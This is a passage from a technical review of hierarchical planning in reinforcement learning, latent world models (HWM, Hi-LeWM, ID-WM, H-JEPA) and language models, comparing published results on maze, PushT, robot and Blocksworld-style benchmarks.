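Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy comes from exploration, with some from multi-step rewards. They tested only a few designs and tasks, and didn't test whether hierarchy helps agents transfer skills to new tasks. They also gave the agents the ant's x and y coordinates as the subgoal space, which makes random goals unusually useful.

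### Evidence from fixed datasets

Zhou and Kao compare HIQL, which passes subgoals from a high-level policy to a low-level one, with a flat policy trained on the same kind of value function. In a large ant maze, HIQL succeeds in about 90% of trials and the flat policy in 16%. Exploration can't explain this gain, because both agents learn only from recorded data. Multi-step rewards can't explain it either, because HIQL doesn't use them to train its value function.

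To find the cause, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy that used subgoals only to judge which recorded actions were good. It reached 55%, so clearer value differences explain part of the gain. They attribute much of the rest to the recorded data, which contain many good actions for reaching a state a few steps ahead but few for reaching any particular distant goal.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data would make a hierarchy unnecessary. They used four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks for learning from recordings: moving eight cubes, solving two sizes of the Lights Out puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The datasets had up to a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual size. To isolate the problem of long tasks, they supplied exact states instead of images and removed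 goals unlike those in the data.

None of the four flat methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million weights, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem. On versions with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, the same methods improved well with more data.

Park and colleagues attribute the problem to the long horizon and separate two effects, the first of which concerns values. A one-step method computes each value from the estimate one step later, so errors add up. They tested this on a "combination lock" of up to 4,096 states, where one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. With 4,096 states and a bias of 0.01 added by every estimate, the error at the first state would reach 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets. In the experiment, both versions were about equally consistent from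 one estimate to the next, but the one-step version's values were much further from the truth.

The second effect is on the policy, because the best action for a distant goal depends on the layout of everything in between. Imitation learning isolates this effect because it uses no value estimates. With eight cubes, flat imitation never succeeded, but imitation split into a subgoal policy and an action policy sometimes did.

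The paper's own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. It samples several subgoals from a policy trained to imitate the recordings and picks the one with the highest estimated value. A second policy, also trained to imitate the recordings, then chooses the actions. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with nontrivial success on all four tasks, but no method mastered all of them, and more data sometimes made the results worse.

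Multi-step targets without a hierarchy also helped on many of the tasks, as Nachum and colleagues would expect. However, these targets can favour the worse action. Suppose the agent can reach the goal in 4 steps after action A, but the people who made the recordings usually wandered and took 12. After action B, they always took 8. A 12-step target then favours B, and more recordings of the same kind won't correct this, whereas one-step learning can find the shorter route after A. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes nearly optimal behaviour within short segments. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a broader objection, describing three ways a shortened horizon can make it impossible to identify the best policy.

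### Distilling two policies into one

Zhou and Kao also tested whether the agent needs the hierarchy after training. Their method, SAW, first trains a low-level policy on nearby subgoals. It then trains a flat policy to choose, for a distant goal g, the actions that the low-level policy would choose for a subgoal w. The subgoals come straight from the recordings, so no network has to generate them. The main part of the loss is

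average of exp(β A) × D( flat policy for g, low-level policy for w )

where A is the progress from s to w as in HIQL, β sets how strongly progress counts, and D measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. Subgoals that bring the agent nearer to g thus have the most influence. A second term rewards imitation of good recorded actions directly.

The table gives success rates in percent on standard OGBench datasets. "Best earlier flat method" is the best of five on each row.

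| Task | Best earlier flat method | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 83 | 91 | 90 |
| Ant, giant maze | 16 | 65 | 73 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 24 | 49 | 46 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 12 | 35 |
| Two cubes | 40 | 6 | 40 |
| Three cubes | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 84 | 53 | 82 |
| Ant, giant maze, from images | 47 | 6 | 10 |

SAW matches or beats HIQL nearly everywhere, so a single network can represent what the two levels learned. This supports Nachum and colleagues' claim that the final policy needn't be hierarchical. SAW still depends on a policy trained over short distances, which supports Park and colleagues. In the giant maze with images, the value function diverged during training for both HIQL and SAW, and neither using a second level nor distilling it made up for that.

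## World models that plan from coarse steps to fine ones

In HIQL and Director, trained policies choose both the subgoals and the actions, but a system can instead use a planner at each level. The high-level planner uses a slow world model, whose steps each cover a long stretch of time, to search for a route to the goal. The low-level planner then uses a fast world model to search for the primitive actions that lead to the next point on that route. Four studies from 2026 test this idea, three of them co-authored by LeCun. Their results range from large gains on a real robot to a hierarchy that did worse than the flat planner inside it.

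### Two searches and one subgoal

As before, z[1] and z_goal are the latent states of the current image and the goal image. The fast model F₁ predicts the next latent state from a primitive action. The slow model F₂ predicts a state further ahead from a macro-action m, a short vector that stands for all the primitive actions in between. During training, an action encoder A computes this vector from recorded actions:

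m = A(a[t], a[t+1], …, a[t+k−1])

The encoder trains together with F₂ to predict the latent state at the end of the run, so m has to preserve whatever determines where the actions lead.

Planning has four steps:

1. Search for the macro-actions that bring the slow model's last prediction closest to the goal: minimise over m[1], …, m[H]: ‖F₂(z[1]; m[1], …, m[H]) − z_goal‖
2. Take the first predicted state on this route as the subgoal: g = F₂(z[1]; m[1])
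3. Search for the primitive actions that reach the subgoal: minimise over a[1], …, a[h]: ‖F₁(z[1]; a[1], …, a[h]) − g‖
4. Execute the first few actions, encode a new image and start again.

Only the subgoal passes to the lower level, so the system never has to turn the macro-action back into movements and needs no trained low-level policy. It uses the distance to the goal instead of a reward, and it needs no further training for a new goal.

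This makes both searches shorter. For a goal 75 steps away in PushT, one flat planner searches over 15 blocks of ten numbers each, and every rollout applies the model 15 times. The hierarchical version searches over five macro-actions and then over five blocks, so each rollout applies a model at most five times.

One step of the slow model can also span a detour, such as reaching for a cup before moving it. If the slow model's first predicted state shows the gripper at the cup, the fast planner can aim directly for that state.

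### HWM: two timescales in one latent space

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) introduced HWM, a system of this kind. Its slow and fast models share a latent space, so the fast planner can compare its predictions directly with the subgoal. The researchers added a slow model to three existing flat ones: V-JEPA 2-AC for a real robot arm, DINO-WM for PushT and PLDM for mazes. The table shows success rates in percent.

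| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Robot: pick and place a cup | 0 | 70 |
| Robot: pick and place a box | 0 | 60 |
| Robot: open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |
| PushT, goal 25 steps away | 84 | 89 |
| PushT, 50 steps | 55 | 78 |
| PushT, 75 steps | 17 | 61 |
| New mazes, short routes | 100 | 100 |
| New mazes, medium routes | 84 | 95 |
| New mazes, long routes | 44 | 83 |

The robot's world models learned from about 130 hours of recordings without rewards or task labels. For each task, the planner received one goal image and the arm's final pose. Each object had ten start-goal pairs, with five trials per pair. Repeated trials of a pair usually ended the same way, so the 50 trials per object are closer to ten independent tests than to 50.

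Another experiment shows why the flat planner failed. With a picture of the arm at the point of grasping the object as a subgoal, its success rate rose from 0% to 80% for both the cup and the box. The fast world model could therefore predict grasping well enough, but the flat search had failed to find the detour. HWM found most of the necessary subgoals by itself.

On PushT, a flat model with about as many weights as the whole hierarchy solved only 35% of the problems at 50 steps, fewer than the smaller flat model did, so the hierarchy's gain there doesn't come from its extra weights. The size of the gain on long maze routes is less certain, because a second comparison in the same paper gives the flat planner 63% instead of 44%.

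On robot video, the fast model predicted more accurately up to one second ahead. Beyond 1.5 seconds, a single step of the slow model was more accurate than a chain of fast steps. On long maze routes, lengthening each slow step from six time steps to twelve raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, but lengthening it to fourteen lowered the rate slightly, to 75%.

The size of the macro-action matters too. In the mazes, success on long routes fell from 83% to 37% when the slow planner searched over all the primitive actions in each step instead of eight-number macro-actions. On the robot, macro-actions of four numbers worked best. The slow planner couldn't represent a valid route with fewer numbers, and with more it proposed subgoals that could only be reached by a detour, which the fast planner couldn't find.

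### Hi-LeWM: a hierarchy that made planning worse

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried the same scheme on LeWM. Their system, Hi-LeWM, leaves the trained LeWM unchanged and adds only a slow model and an action encoder. They tested it on PushT, taking each goal from 25, 50 or 75 steps after the start in the same recording. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
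|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWM | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| Hierarchy with unrestricted search | 89.3 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Hierarchy with search near recorded macro-actions | 88.7 | 48.7 | 32.7 |
| The same, with all subgoals fixed at the start | 70.7 | 64.0 | 22.0 |

The plain hierarchy was worse than the flat planner at every distance. Even its 89.3% came from a slow planner that looked only one step ahead.

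To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced the slow planner's subgoals with actual latent states from later in the recording. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, well above the flat planner. The fast planner could therefore reach good subgoals, but the slow planner was supplying bad ones.

They then compared the slow model's predictions with two future states from the recording. With macro-actions encoded from the recorded actions, the squared error was 0.081 for the first state and 0.216 for the second. With macro-actions chosen by CEM, it was 0.347 for the first and 0.011 for the second. The second error was small because CEM chose macro-actions to bring the last prediction close to the goal, not because the model had become more accurate. CEM did not take into account the intermediate prediction, which the fast planner receives as its subgoal.

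The search could do this because a macro-action in Hi-LeWM has 32 numbers, and many combinations of them correspond to no real sequence of actions. The slow model was trained only on macro-actions from recordings, yet it returns a prediction for any combination. The result is model exploitation at the upper level. The decoded subgoals are evidence of this, because they were blurred and often matched no position that the block could reach. A large first error alone wouldn't prove it, since an equally good route would also pass through a different intermediate state.

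**Searching near the data.** The repair starts from a bank of macro-action sequences encoded from the training recordings. Each candidate is one of these sequences plus a small random change,

candidate = recorded sequence + λ × noise

where λ limits how far the search can stray. This more than doubled the success rate at 75 steps, from 15.3% to 32.7%, but at 50 steps the hierarchy still trailed the flat planner.

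In a second change, the planner chose all the subgoals at the start of the episode and moved on to the next one after a fixed time, while the fast planner kept replanning. This raised success to 64.0% at 50 steps. It lowered success to 22.0% at 75 steps, probably because a fixed list of subgoals can't be corrected when an early prediction is wrong.

These gains are somewhat uncertain. Caselli and colleagues report results from the best of the settings they tried. At 50 and 75 steps, they tried eight settings for the repaired hierarchy but only three for the flat planner. Results also depended on the task. On Cube, even the unrepaired hierarchy reached 66.7% at 75 steps, compared with 53.3% for flat LeWM.

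HWM may have avoided the worst of this problem because it restricts its search. It records the macro-actions from training and clips every number in a candidate to the range covering the middle 96% of the recorded values. It also uses a much larger world model for PushT. Caselli and colleagues warn against reading their result as a general limit of hierarchy.

Limiting the planner to a fixed vocabulary of 128 macro-actions raised success at 75 steps to 34%, from 20% with ordinary macro-actions in the same test. With a vocabulary of only 16, success stayed at 20%.

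### ID-WM: searching over reachable states

A more thorough solution removes macro-actions from the upper level. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-WM, which replaces the slow model with a diffusion model that generates states the agent could reach within a given time.

The version they use adds no randomness after the initial noise vector n, so the current state and n fully determine the result:

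s′ = G(s, n)

The noise vector takes the place of the macro-action. The slow planner uses CEM to

minimise over n[1], …, n[H]: ‖ŝ[H] − s_goal‖ + α × penalty

where ŝ[i] = G(ŝ[i−1], n[i]). Typical noise should give a state like those that followed s in the recordings, whereas an arbitrary macro-action may correspond to nothing at all. The fast planner then works out which actions lead there.

A search can still exploit the diffusion model by finding unusual noise that makes it generate an impossible state. The penalty therefore grows when any number in n lies outside the range from −2 to 2, as only about 5% of the numbers in normal noise do. Planning with the penalty consistently worked better than without it.

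In the main tests, the models received exact positions instead of images. On PushT with random start and goal positions, ID-WM succeeded in 77% of trials, a flat planner in 21% and HWM in 20%. When the training data also included shifted and rotated copies of the recordings, ID-WM reached 100%, but the other two scored below 20%. In a medium-sized maze, the flat planner already reached 97%, so the hierarchy could add little.

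ID-WM took 53 seconds of computation to reach a goal and the flat planner took 17, so Zhou and colleagues let the flat planner replan three times as often. Its success rate on PushT with random goals rose only from 21% to 28%. They attribute the remaining failures to growing prediction errors rather than a lack of search. But replanning can also keep returning to the same local minimum, as in the stalls that Lee and colleagues studied, and the test doesn't separate these causes.

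The best results came from dividing the work evenly between the levels. In the version trained with shifted and rotated copies, 25 subgoals one model step apart gave a success rate of 6%, while five subgoals five steps apart covered the same distance and gave 96%. With 25 subgoals five steps apart, the rate fell to 38%, so a long chain of coarse steps also lowers the success rate.

A further experiment used images and DINO-WM as the fast model. The table shows success rates in percent.

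| PushT from images | DINO-WM | HWM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 25 steps away | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| 50 steps | 16 | 46 | 60 |
| 75 steps | 0 | 14 | 50 |
| Random start and goal | 0 | 2 | 26 |

ID-WM was clearly ahead at longer distances, but HWM scored 14% at 75 steps, far below the 61% reported in its own paper. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild this version of HWM because its code wasn't public. DINO-WM also did worse than in the HWM paper, so the tests may have been harder. The comparison supports ID-WM within this set-up, but it doesn't show that ID-WM would beat the original HWM.

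ID-WM could also have trouble in environments that involve chance. Its upper level learns which states tend to follow others, but not which actions caused them. If a door sometimes opens by itself, the planner might choose the open door as a subgoal even though no action can open it. The block and maze tests don't cover this case.

### H-JEPA: a separate latent space for each level

HWM's slow planner has to predict the same kind of latent state as the fast one. For a walking robot, this state may include the pose of every leg, which is hard to predict far in advance and doesn't matter for the route. H-JEPA, by Zhang and colleagues, gives each level its own latent space. Of the four systems, it is closest to the stack of models that LeCun proposed in 2022.

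The first level is LeWM. An encoder E₂ converts its latent state into a level-2 state, E₃ converts that into a level-3 state, and so on. Each level has its own predictor, and one step at each higher level covers two steps of the level below. In the simulated tasks, a level-1 step lasts 5 time steps, so steps at levels 2, 3 and 4 last 10, 20 and 40. All levels train together, each with LeWM's prediction loss and protection against collapse, and gradients from the upper levels also reach the encoders below.

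With two levels, let z₁ and z₂ be the latent states at each level. The upper planner looks for macro-actions that

minimise ‖ẑ₂[H] − E₂(z_goal)‖²

and passes its first predicted state ẑ₂[1] down. The lower planner looks for primitive actions that

minimise ‖E₂(ẑ₁[2]) − ẑ₂[1]‖²

The lower level predicts two steps in its own detailed space, then converts the result into the upper space to compare it with the subgoal. If E₂ has dropped the leg pose, the subgoal specifies only where the robot should be, so the lower level can choose any suitable pose. All levels search by gradient descent, and the upper ones stay within the range of macro-actions seen in training, much as in HWM.

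Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 50 problems per task, with three training runs. In Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. In the four-room task, the agent shares the space with a distracting dot. The last column gives results for a flat planner that uses the three-level model's level-1 predictions but measures the distance to the goal in whichever of the two upper latent spaces gave the better result.

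| Success (%) | Flat LeWM | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels | Flat planning with an upper-level distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18.0 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 63.3 | 22.0 |
| Four rooms | 40.7 | 81.3 | 96.0 | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Cube | 32.0 | 47.3 | 60.0 | 55.3 | 28.0 |
| PushT | 40.0 | 45.3 | 17.3 | 0.7 | 28.0 |

Planning with three levels worked best on three of the four tasks and needed less computation than flat planning to reach the same success rate. The drop from 73.3% to 63.3% on Visual AntMaze may be due to chance, because the standard errors are 3.5 and 7.7 points.

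### Better distances or shorter subproblems?

A hierarchy lets the planner measure progress towards the goal in a more abstract space, and it divides a long search into short ones. Zhang and colleagues tested these two changes separately.

The last column of the table shows the effect of the abstract distance alone. In the four-room task, this distance accounts for much of the gain. Flat planning solved 43.3% of the problems with the three-level model's own level-1 distance and 71.3% with the abstract distance. On Cube and PushT, the abstract distance made no clear difference.

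To isolate the effect of the shorter searches, the researchers built a version of HWM with the same code, data and number of levels as H-JEPA but a single latent space. On average, it beat flat LeWM on all four tasks. It did about as well as H-JEPA in the four-room task and on PushT, and somewhat worse on Cube.

On Visual AntMaze, the abstract distance and the shorter searches reinforce each other. The abstract distance alone gave 22.0%, only slightly more than flat LeWM, and shorter searches alone gave a little over half of H-JEPA's 73.3%. These separate gains add up to much less than the 55 points H-JEPA gained over LeWM. A plausible reason is that a flat gradient search can't make good use of a better distance over 23 model steps, while a short search still goes wrong if its subgoal includes an unpredictable leg pose.

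How the planner's cost changes along successful recordings helps explain why short searches work. Ideally, the cost should fall steadily as the agent approaches its target. Zhang and colleagues scored this on a scale where 1 means the cost falls at every step and 0 means it has no consistent trend. The level-1 cost scored between 0.48 and 0.75 for the final goal, depending on the task, and between 0.89 and 1.00 for the next subgoal. A planner that follows subgoals therefore meets fewer stretches where the right move raises the cost. However, these scores describe only successful recorded routes, and a search may stray from them.

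Flat LeWM with Yu and Ye's step distance did about as well as three-level H-JEPA on average over the same four tasks, so a hierarchy isn't the only way to obtain these gains. H-JEPA was about 15 points better on Visual AntMaze and 17 points better in the four-room task, but 34 points worse on PushT. H-JEPA's abstract distance had a weak result on Visual AntMaze, but this doesn't show that distance is unimportant there, because the step distance helped flat planning far more.

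In September, a separate group presented a similar design, Dual-WM, in *Beyond a single latent space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026). Dual-WM also gives its two levels separate latent spaces. Training pulls the macro-actions towards a standard Gaussian, so the later search can sample from roughly the distribution the slow model saw. Dual-WM therefore addresses the problem found in Hi-LeWM by changing the training rather than the search. Near the end of an episode, the fast planner stops following subgoals and plans directly towards the goal image, because two states that look the same at the upper level can still differ in details that matter for success.

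On PushT goals 100 steps away, Dual-WM succeeded in 41.3% of trials, HWM in 31.0% and flat LeWM in 20.0%. Dual-WM's average success rate over five tasks at this distance was 69.5%, compared with 38.6% for LeWM. Unlike in H-JEPA, the upper level's loss in Dual-WM doesn't change the low-level encoder, so a working hierarchy doesn't need every part to be trained on one combined loss.

One of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments supports this. They trained a two-level model for Visual AntMaze one level at a time, using recordings of random exploration for the fast model (level 1) and recordings of purposeful walks for the slow model (level 2). It solved 67% of the problems, compared with 54% for the best model with both levels trained together. Swapping the two kinds of recordings reduced success to 2%. The fast model seems to need varied movements and the slow model trajectories that lead somewhere,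 and joint training on the same recordings can't give each level different data.

### Which details the higher levels drop

H-JEPA's upper levels can learn to ignore the legs through their training loss, which penalises errors in predicting the latent state. The gradient of this loss also updates the encoder, so the encoder can lower the loss by leaving out details that are unpredictable at its timescale. The protection against collapse forces it to keep something that varies.

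The distracting dot in the four-room task illustrates this. It moves smoothly but jumps to a random place every 35 time steps on average. The chance of at least one jump during a single prediction is about 13% at level 1 (1 − e^(−5/35)) and about 68% at level 4 (1 − e^(−40/35)). Probes located the controlled agent accurately at every level, but they located the dot less and less accurately at higher levels. Similarly, the upper levels in Visual AntMaze kept the robot's position but lost much of its leg pose. The macro-actions probably contribute to this, since a level-2 macro-action summarises ten commands to eight joints in only four numbers.

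The effect appeared only where some parts of the scene change much faster than others. Zhang and colleagues measured the typical frequency of each part and divided the highest by the lowest. The ratio was between 3.1 and 12.7 in the four-room task, Visual AntMaze and a simulated humanoid task, where level 2 lost fast detail. It was only 1.2 to 1.6 on PushT, Cube and the DROID robot recordings, where level 2 kept about the same information as level 1. A block that moves only while the agent is pushing it changes at a similar pace to the agent, so level 2 has no fast detail to discard.

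This is a correlation across six datasets, and frequency is only a rough guide to predictability. For example, a leg swinging in a perfectly regular rhythm moves fast but is predictable. Slow features can also be irrelevant. On DROID, the slowest part of the scene is the background, and LeWM kept the background in slow-feature collapse.

The lack of fast detail explains why an abstract distance doesn't help on PushT, but not why success falls from 45.3% to 17.3% with three levels. Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of training data. Each training example has to fit within one recording, and models with more levels need longer examples. The minimum is 16 time steps for flat LeWM, 61 for three levels and 121 for four. PushT recordings average only about 125 steps, so in each pass through the data, the three-level model trains on 58% as many examples as LeWM, and the four-level model on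 14% as many.

The four-level model fits this explanation well. Even a flat planner using only its first level solved just 1.3% of the problems, so the shortage of data had damaged the whole model. In the three-level model, flat planning on the first level still solved 30.7%, and planning with the full hierarchy solved fewer. But the four-level model for Cube trained on only 42% as many examples as LeWM and still solved 55.3% of its problems, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole reason. The single-space version of HWM also got worse on PushT at three levels, which rules out the separate latent spaces as the main cause.

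### Fixed steps, goal images and simulated tasks

All these systems divide time without regard to what is happening. H-JEPA uses a fixed number of time steps at each level, and ID-WM generates subgoals a fixed distance apart. HWM trains on fixed intervals in the mazes and on randomly chosen ones elsewhere. An option such as "grasp the cup" ends when the gripper has closed, but a fixed step may end halfway through the grasp. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* suggests replacing these intervals with learned subgoals, and Zhang and colleagues list variable-length segments as a next step.

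Information also passes mostly from the upper planner to the lower one. The upper planner chooses a subgoal without an estimate from the lower planner of how difficult it would be to reach. Restricting the search to familiar macro-actions or generated states makes a bad subgoal less likely, but it doesn't test whether the lower planner can reach the subgoal from the current state. If it can't, the upper planner receives evidence of the failure only indirectly, through the next image.

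The planning objectives also contain no safety constraints. Adding them only at the upper level wouldn't be enough. A single level-4 step in H-JEPA covers 40 time steps, and the model predicts only the state at the end, so a robot could cross a forbidden area between two permitted subgoals. The lower planner could check the states in between, but only after the upper planner has chosen a subgoal, which may have no safe route to it.

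Most of the evidence comes from simulated tasks with a fixed camera and background. Of the four main studies, only HWM's includes trials on a real robot. In Zhang and colleagues' offline test on DROID, plans made with two levels followed the human operators' paths more closely than plans made with one, and H-JEPA did better than the single-space version of HWM. But no robot carried out these plans, and each plan had to span the whole recording without replanning. In their simulated Cube test, a small advantage in closeness to the reference path came with a large one in successful grasps, so this measure can indicate which planner is better but not by how much.

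The user also has to specify the goal as an image or an exact state. An image of a cup on a shelf specifies the cup's position, the lighting and everything else in view, even if the user only wants the cup off the table. An upper level that drops irrelevant detail reduces this problem, but it learns what to drop during training, before anyone has chosen a goal. Zhang and colleagues propose linking the upper latent spaces to language so that a person could state the goal in words.

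## Language models that plan in text

A large language model accepts goals in words. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its first stage of training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to predict the next token. Reinforcement learning on selected tasks usually follows. The network has no separate world model, cost function or search procedure. Until 2024, tests mostly found that such models planned badly. The best ones now match specialised planning programs on problems written in symbols, so end-to-end training may seem to have solved the problem of combining planning with deep learning.

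### Why researchers thought language models couldn't plan

The benchmark *PlanBench* (2022) turns classical planning problems into text, and GPT-4 did poorly on most of its Blocksworld tests. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared ten ordinary language models on 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the best solved 62.6%. On disguised versions of the same problems, with the actions and relations renamed, no model reached 5%. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. The classical planner Fast Downward, which is unaffected by the new names, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second.

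In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that the models were retrieving approximate plans from their training text. A language model uses the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is, whereas a real search takes longer on harder problems. The models were also bad at checking solutions. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, its results got worse because it rejected correct colourings it had already found.

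They proposed a loop that leaves the checking to other programs:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. External critics test it, for example by checking every precondition.
3. If the plan fails, the loop adds the critics' objections to the prompt and the model tries again.

Any plan that passes the critics is correct if their model of the task is correct. But the loop succeeds only if the language model eventually proposes a good plan. Valmeekam and colleagues report that the loop solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems and 70% in Logistics.

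### When the first step depends on the last

LeCun's formula (1 − e)^n implies that small errors ruin long answers. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) consider this objection incomplete, because a program that checks the output and backtracks could still extract a good plan from a model that predicts each token almost perfectly. They ask whether training produces such a model in the first place.

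Their test uses a star-shaped graph with several arms. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The answer is the path from the centre to the goal. During training, the model receives the correct path up to some node and has to predict the next one. After the first step, this only requires looking up which node follows the current one. The first step is much harder, because the model has to identify which arm contains the goal.

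Once the network has learned the easy lookup, only the first node still provides a training signal, and predicting that node requires a whole chain of correct lookups. A chain with one wrong lookup does no better than a guess, so gradient descent gets no signal from partial progress. Two kinds of network were trained on 200,000 graphs. Both fitted the training data, but on new graphs they did no better than chance, choosing the right arm about one time in five when there were five arms.

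When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the same networks to write the path backwards from the goal, learning improved greatly, and even networks trained from scratch could solve the task. Other training objectives also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next latent state as well as the next token, and the network solves close to 100% of these graphs. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms, where predicting several tokens at once failed. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later node into the training text as a subgoal.

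A model can also avoid the problem by working out the path backwards in writing before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan's training data included no written steps like these, but reasoning models routinely produce them.

### How written reasoning replaces a search procedure

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. A model might first write 30 + 4 − 3 = 31 and reject it. It might then write that 8 × 4 = 32, set the subgoal of making 8 from 25, 30 and 3, and find 30 − 25 + 3 = 8.

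Each attempt is a branch of a search, and the model backtracks when it drops one. The text also serves as memory, since the model can read its earlier attempts and needn't repeat them. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) identifies another useful habit, which is summarizing the finished subtasks and what remains to be done. This weakens the objection about fixed computation, because a model can write more tokens for a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and answered that step-by-step text changes the original task.

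Reinforcement learning can train this behaviour with nothing more than a program that checks the final answer. The model writes several attempts at a problem. Each gets a score R of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, and training changes the weights w in proportion to

average over attempts of (R − R̄) × ∂ log π(text)/∂w

where R̄ is the average score and π(text) is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote. If two of eight attempts are right, R̄ is 0.25. Training then makes the two successful texts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the other six less likely, with a weight of −0.25 each.

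The formula uses only the slope of the text's probability, which changes smoothly with the weights, so the checker and the decision to abandon a branch don't need slopes. This is the sampling method from the two-route example, and its estimates are noisy here too. If all eight attempts fail, every R − R̄ is zero and the model learns nothing, much like Kobayashi and colleagues' simulated ant when it learned over single actions.

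Language models have an advantage here because some of their training text shows people solving problems. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two small models given the same reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen often checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did. When Llama was trained on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, but filler text of the same length didn't help.

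When the examples showed all the habits together, reinforcement learning made checking and backtracking more common but made setting subgoals and working backwards from the target rarer. A reward for the final answer therefore doesn't by itself teach a model to use subgoals, at least in a game as short as Countdown.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training can produce a complete search method in a simplified network. The agent explores a tree it can't see in advance and earns a reward only at the goal. One part of the network looks up which branches the agent has already tried, and another detects dead ends and sends it back. After training on trees one level deep and then two, the agent also succeeds on deeper trees. The proof depends on this training order. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers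 to Reason* (2026) studies a related task, following a chain of connections to its end, and also finds that success depends on the right training data. Both proofs describe how a search can emerge without any gradient passing through it, as it did inside the Sokoban networks, but neither covers a full-sized language model.

### Against classical planners on 360 new problems

Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all ordinary Blocksworld problems, but only 37.3% when random strings replaced the names in the problems, and 23.6% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

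Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since updated it with newer models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, including some Blocksworld problems with hundreds of blocks. Each model received the problem in PDDL and had to write the plan without tools, and a separate program validated every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each model and planner solved.

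| Planner or model | Meaningful names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results overturn the earlier conclusion that language models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small overall lead, but its performance relative to the three classical planners varied widely by domain. It beat all three in four of the eight domains and lost to at least one in the other four. In Rovers, it solved 16 problems, while LAMA solved 34.

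The random names make it less likely that the models were mainly recalling familiar plans. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the domains by their structure alone. But in the four it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with the random names, compared with 141 with the original names. The largest drop, from 25 problems to 18, was in Floortile, which it did recognise.

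Several of the valid plans have more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 has 1,729. By LeCun's formula, a model that gets half of its 200-step plans right must have an error rate below 0.35% per step. But the formula assumes that errors are never corrected, and a reasoning model can find and fix mistakes before giving its final plan.

The models used far more computation than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. The test also accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one.

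### Following actions and listing possibilities

A model can be good at one part of planning and bad at another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested eight planning skills with 130 questions each. They compared statistical models of the answers and found that two separate abilities explained them best:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

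Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each ability, and σ is the sigmoid function, so each factor lies between 0 and 1. Because the factors multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 18%, and raising the first to 1 increases that chance only to 20%.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning is working out which actions are possible now and what state each one produces. Structural enumeration is working out which facts and actions can ever become possible, and which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. These required facts are subgoals called landmarks. Larger models and longer written reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second.

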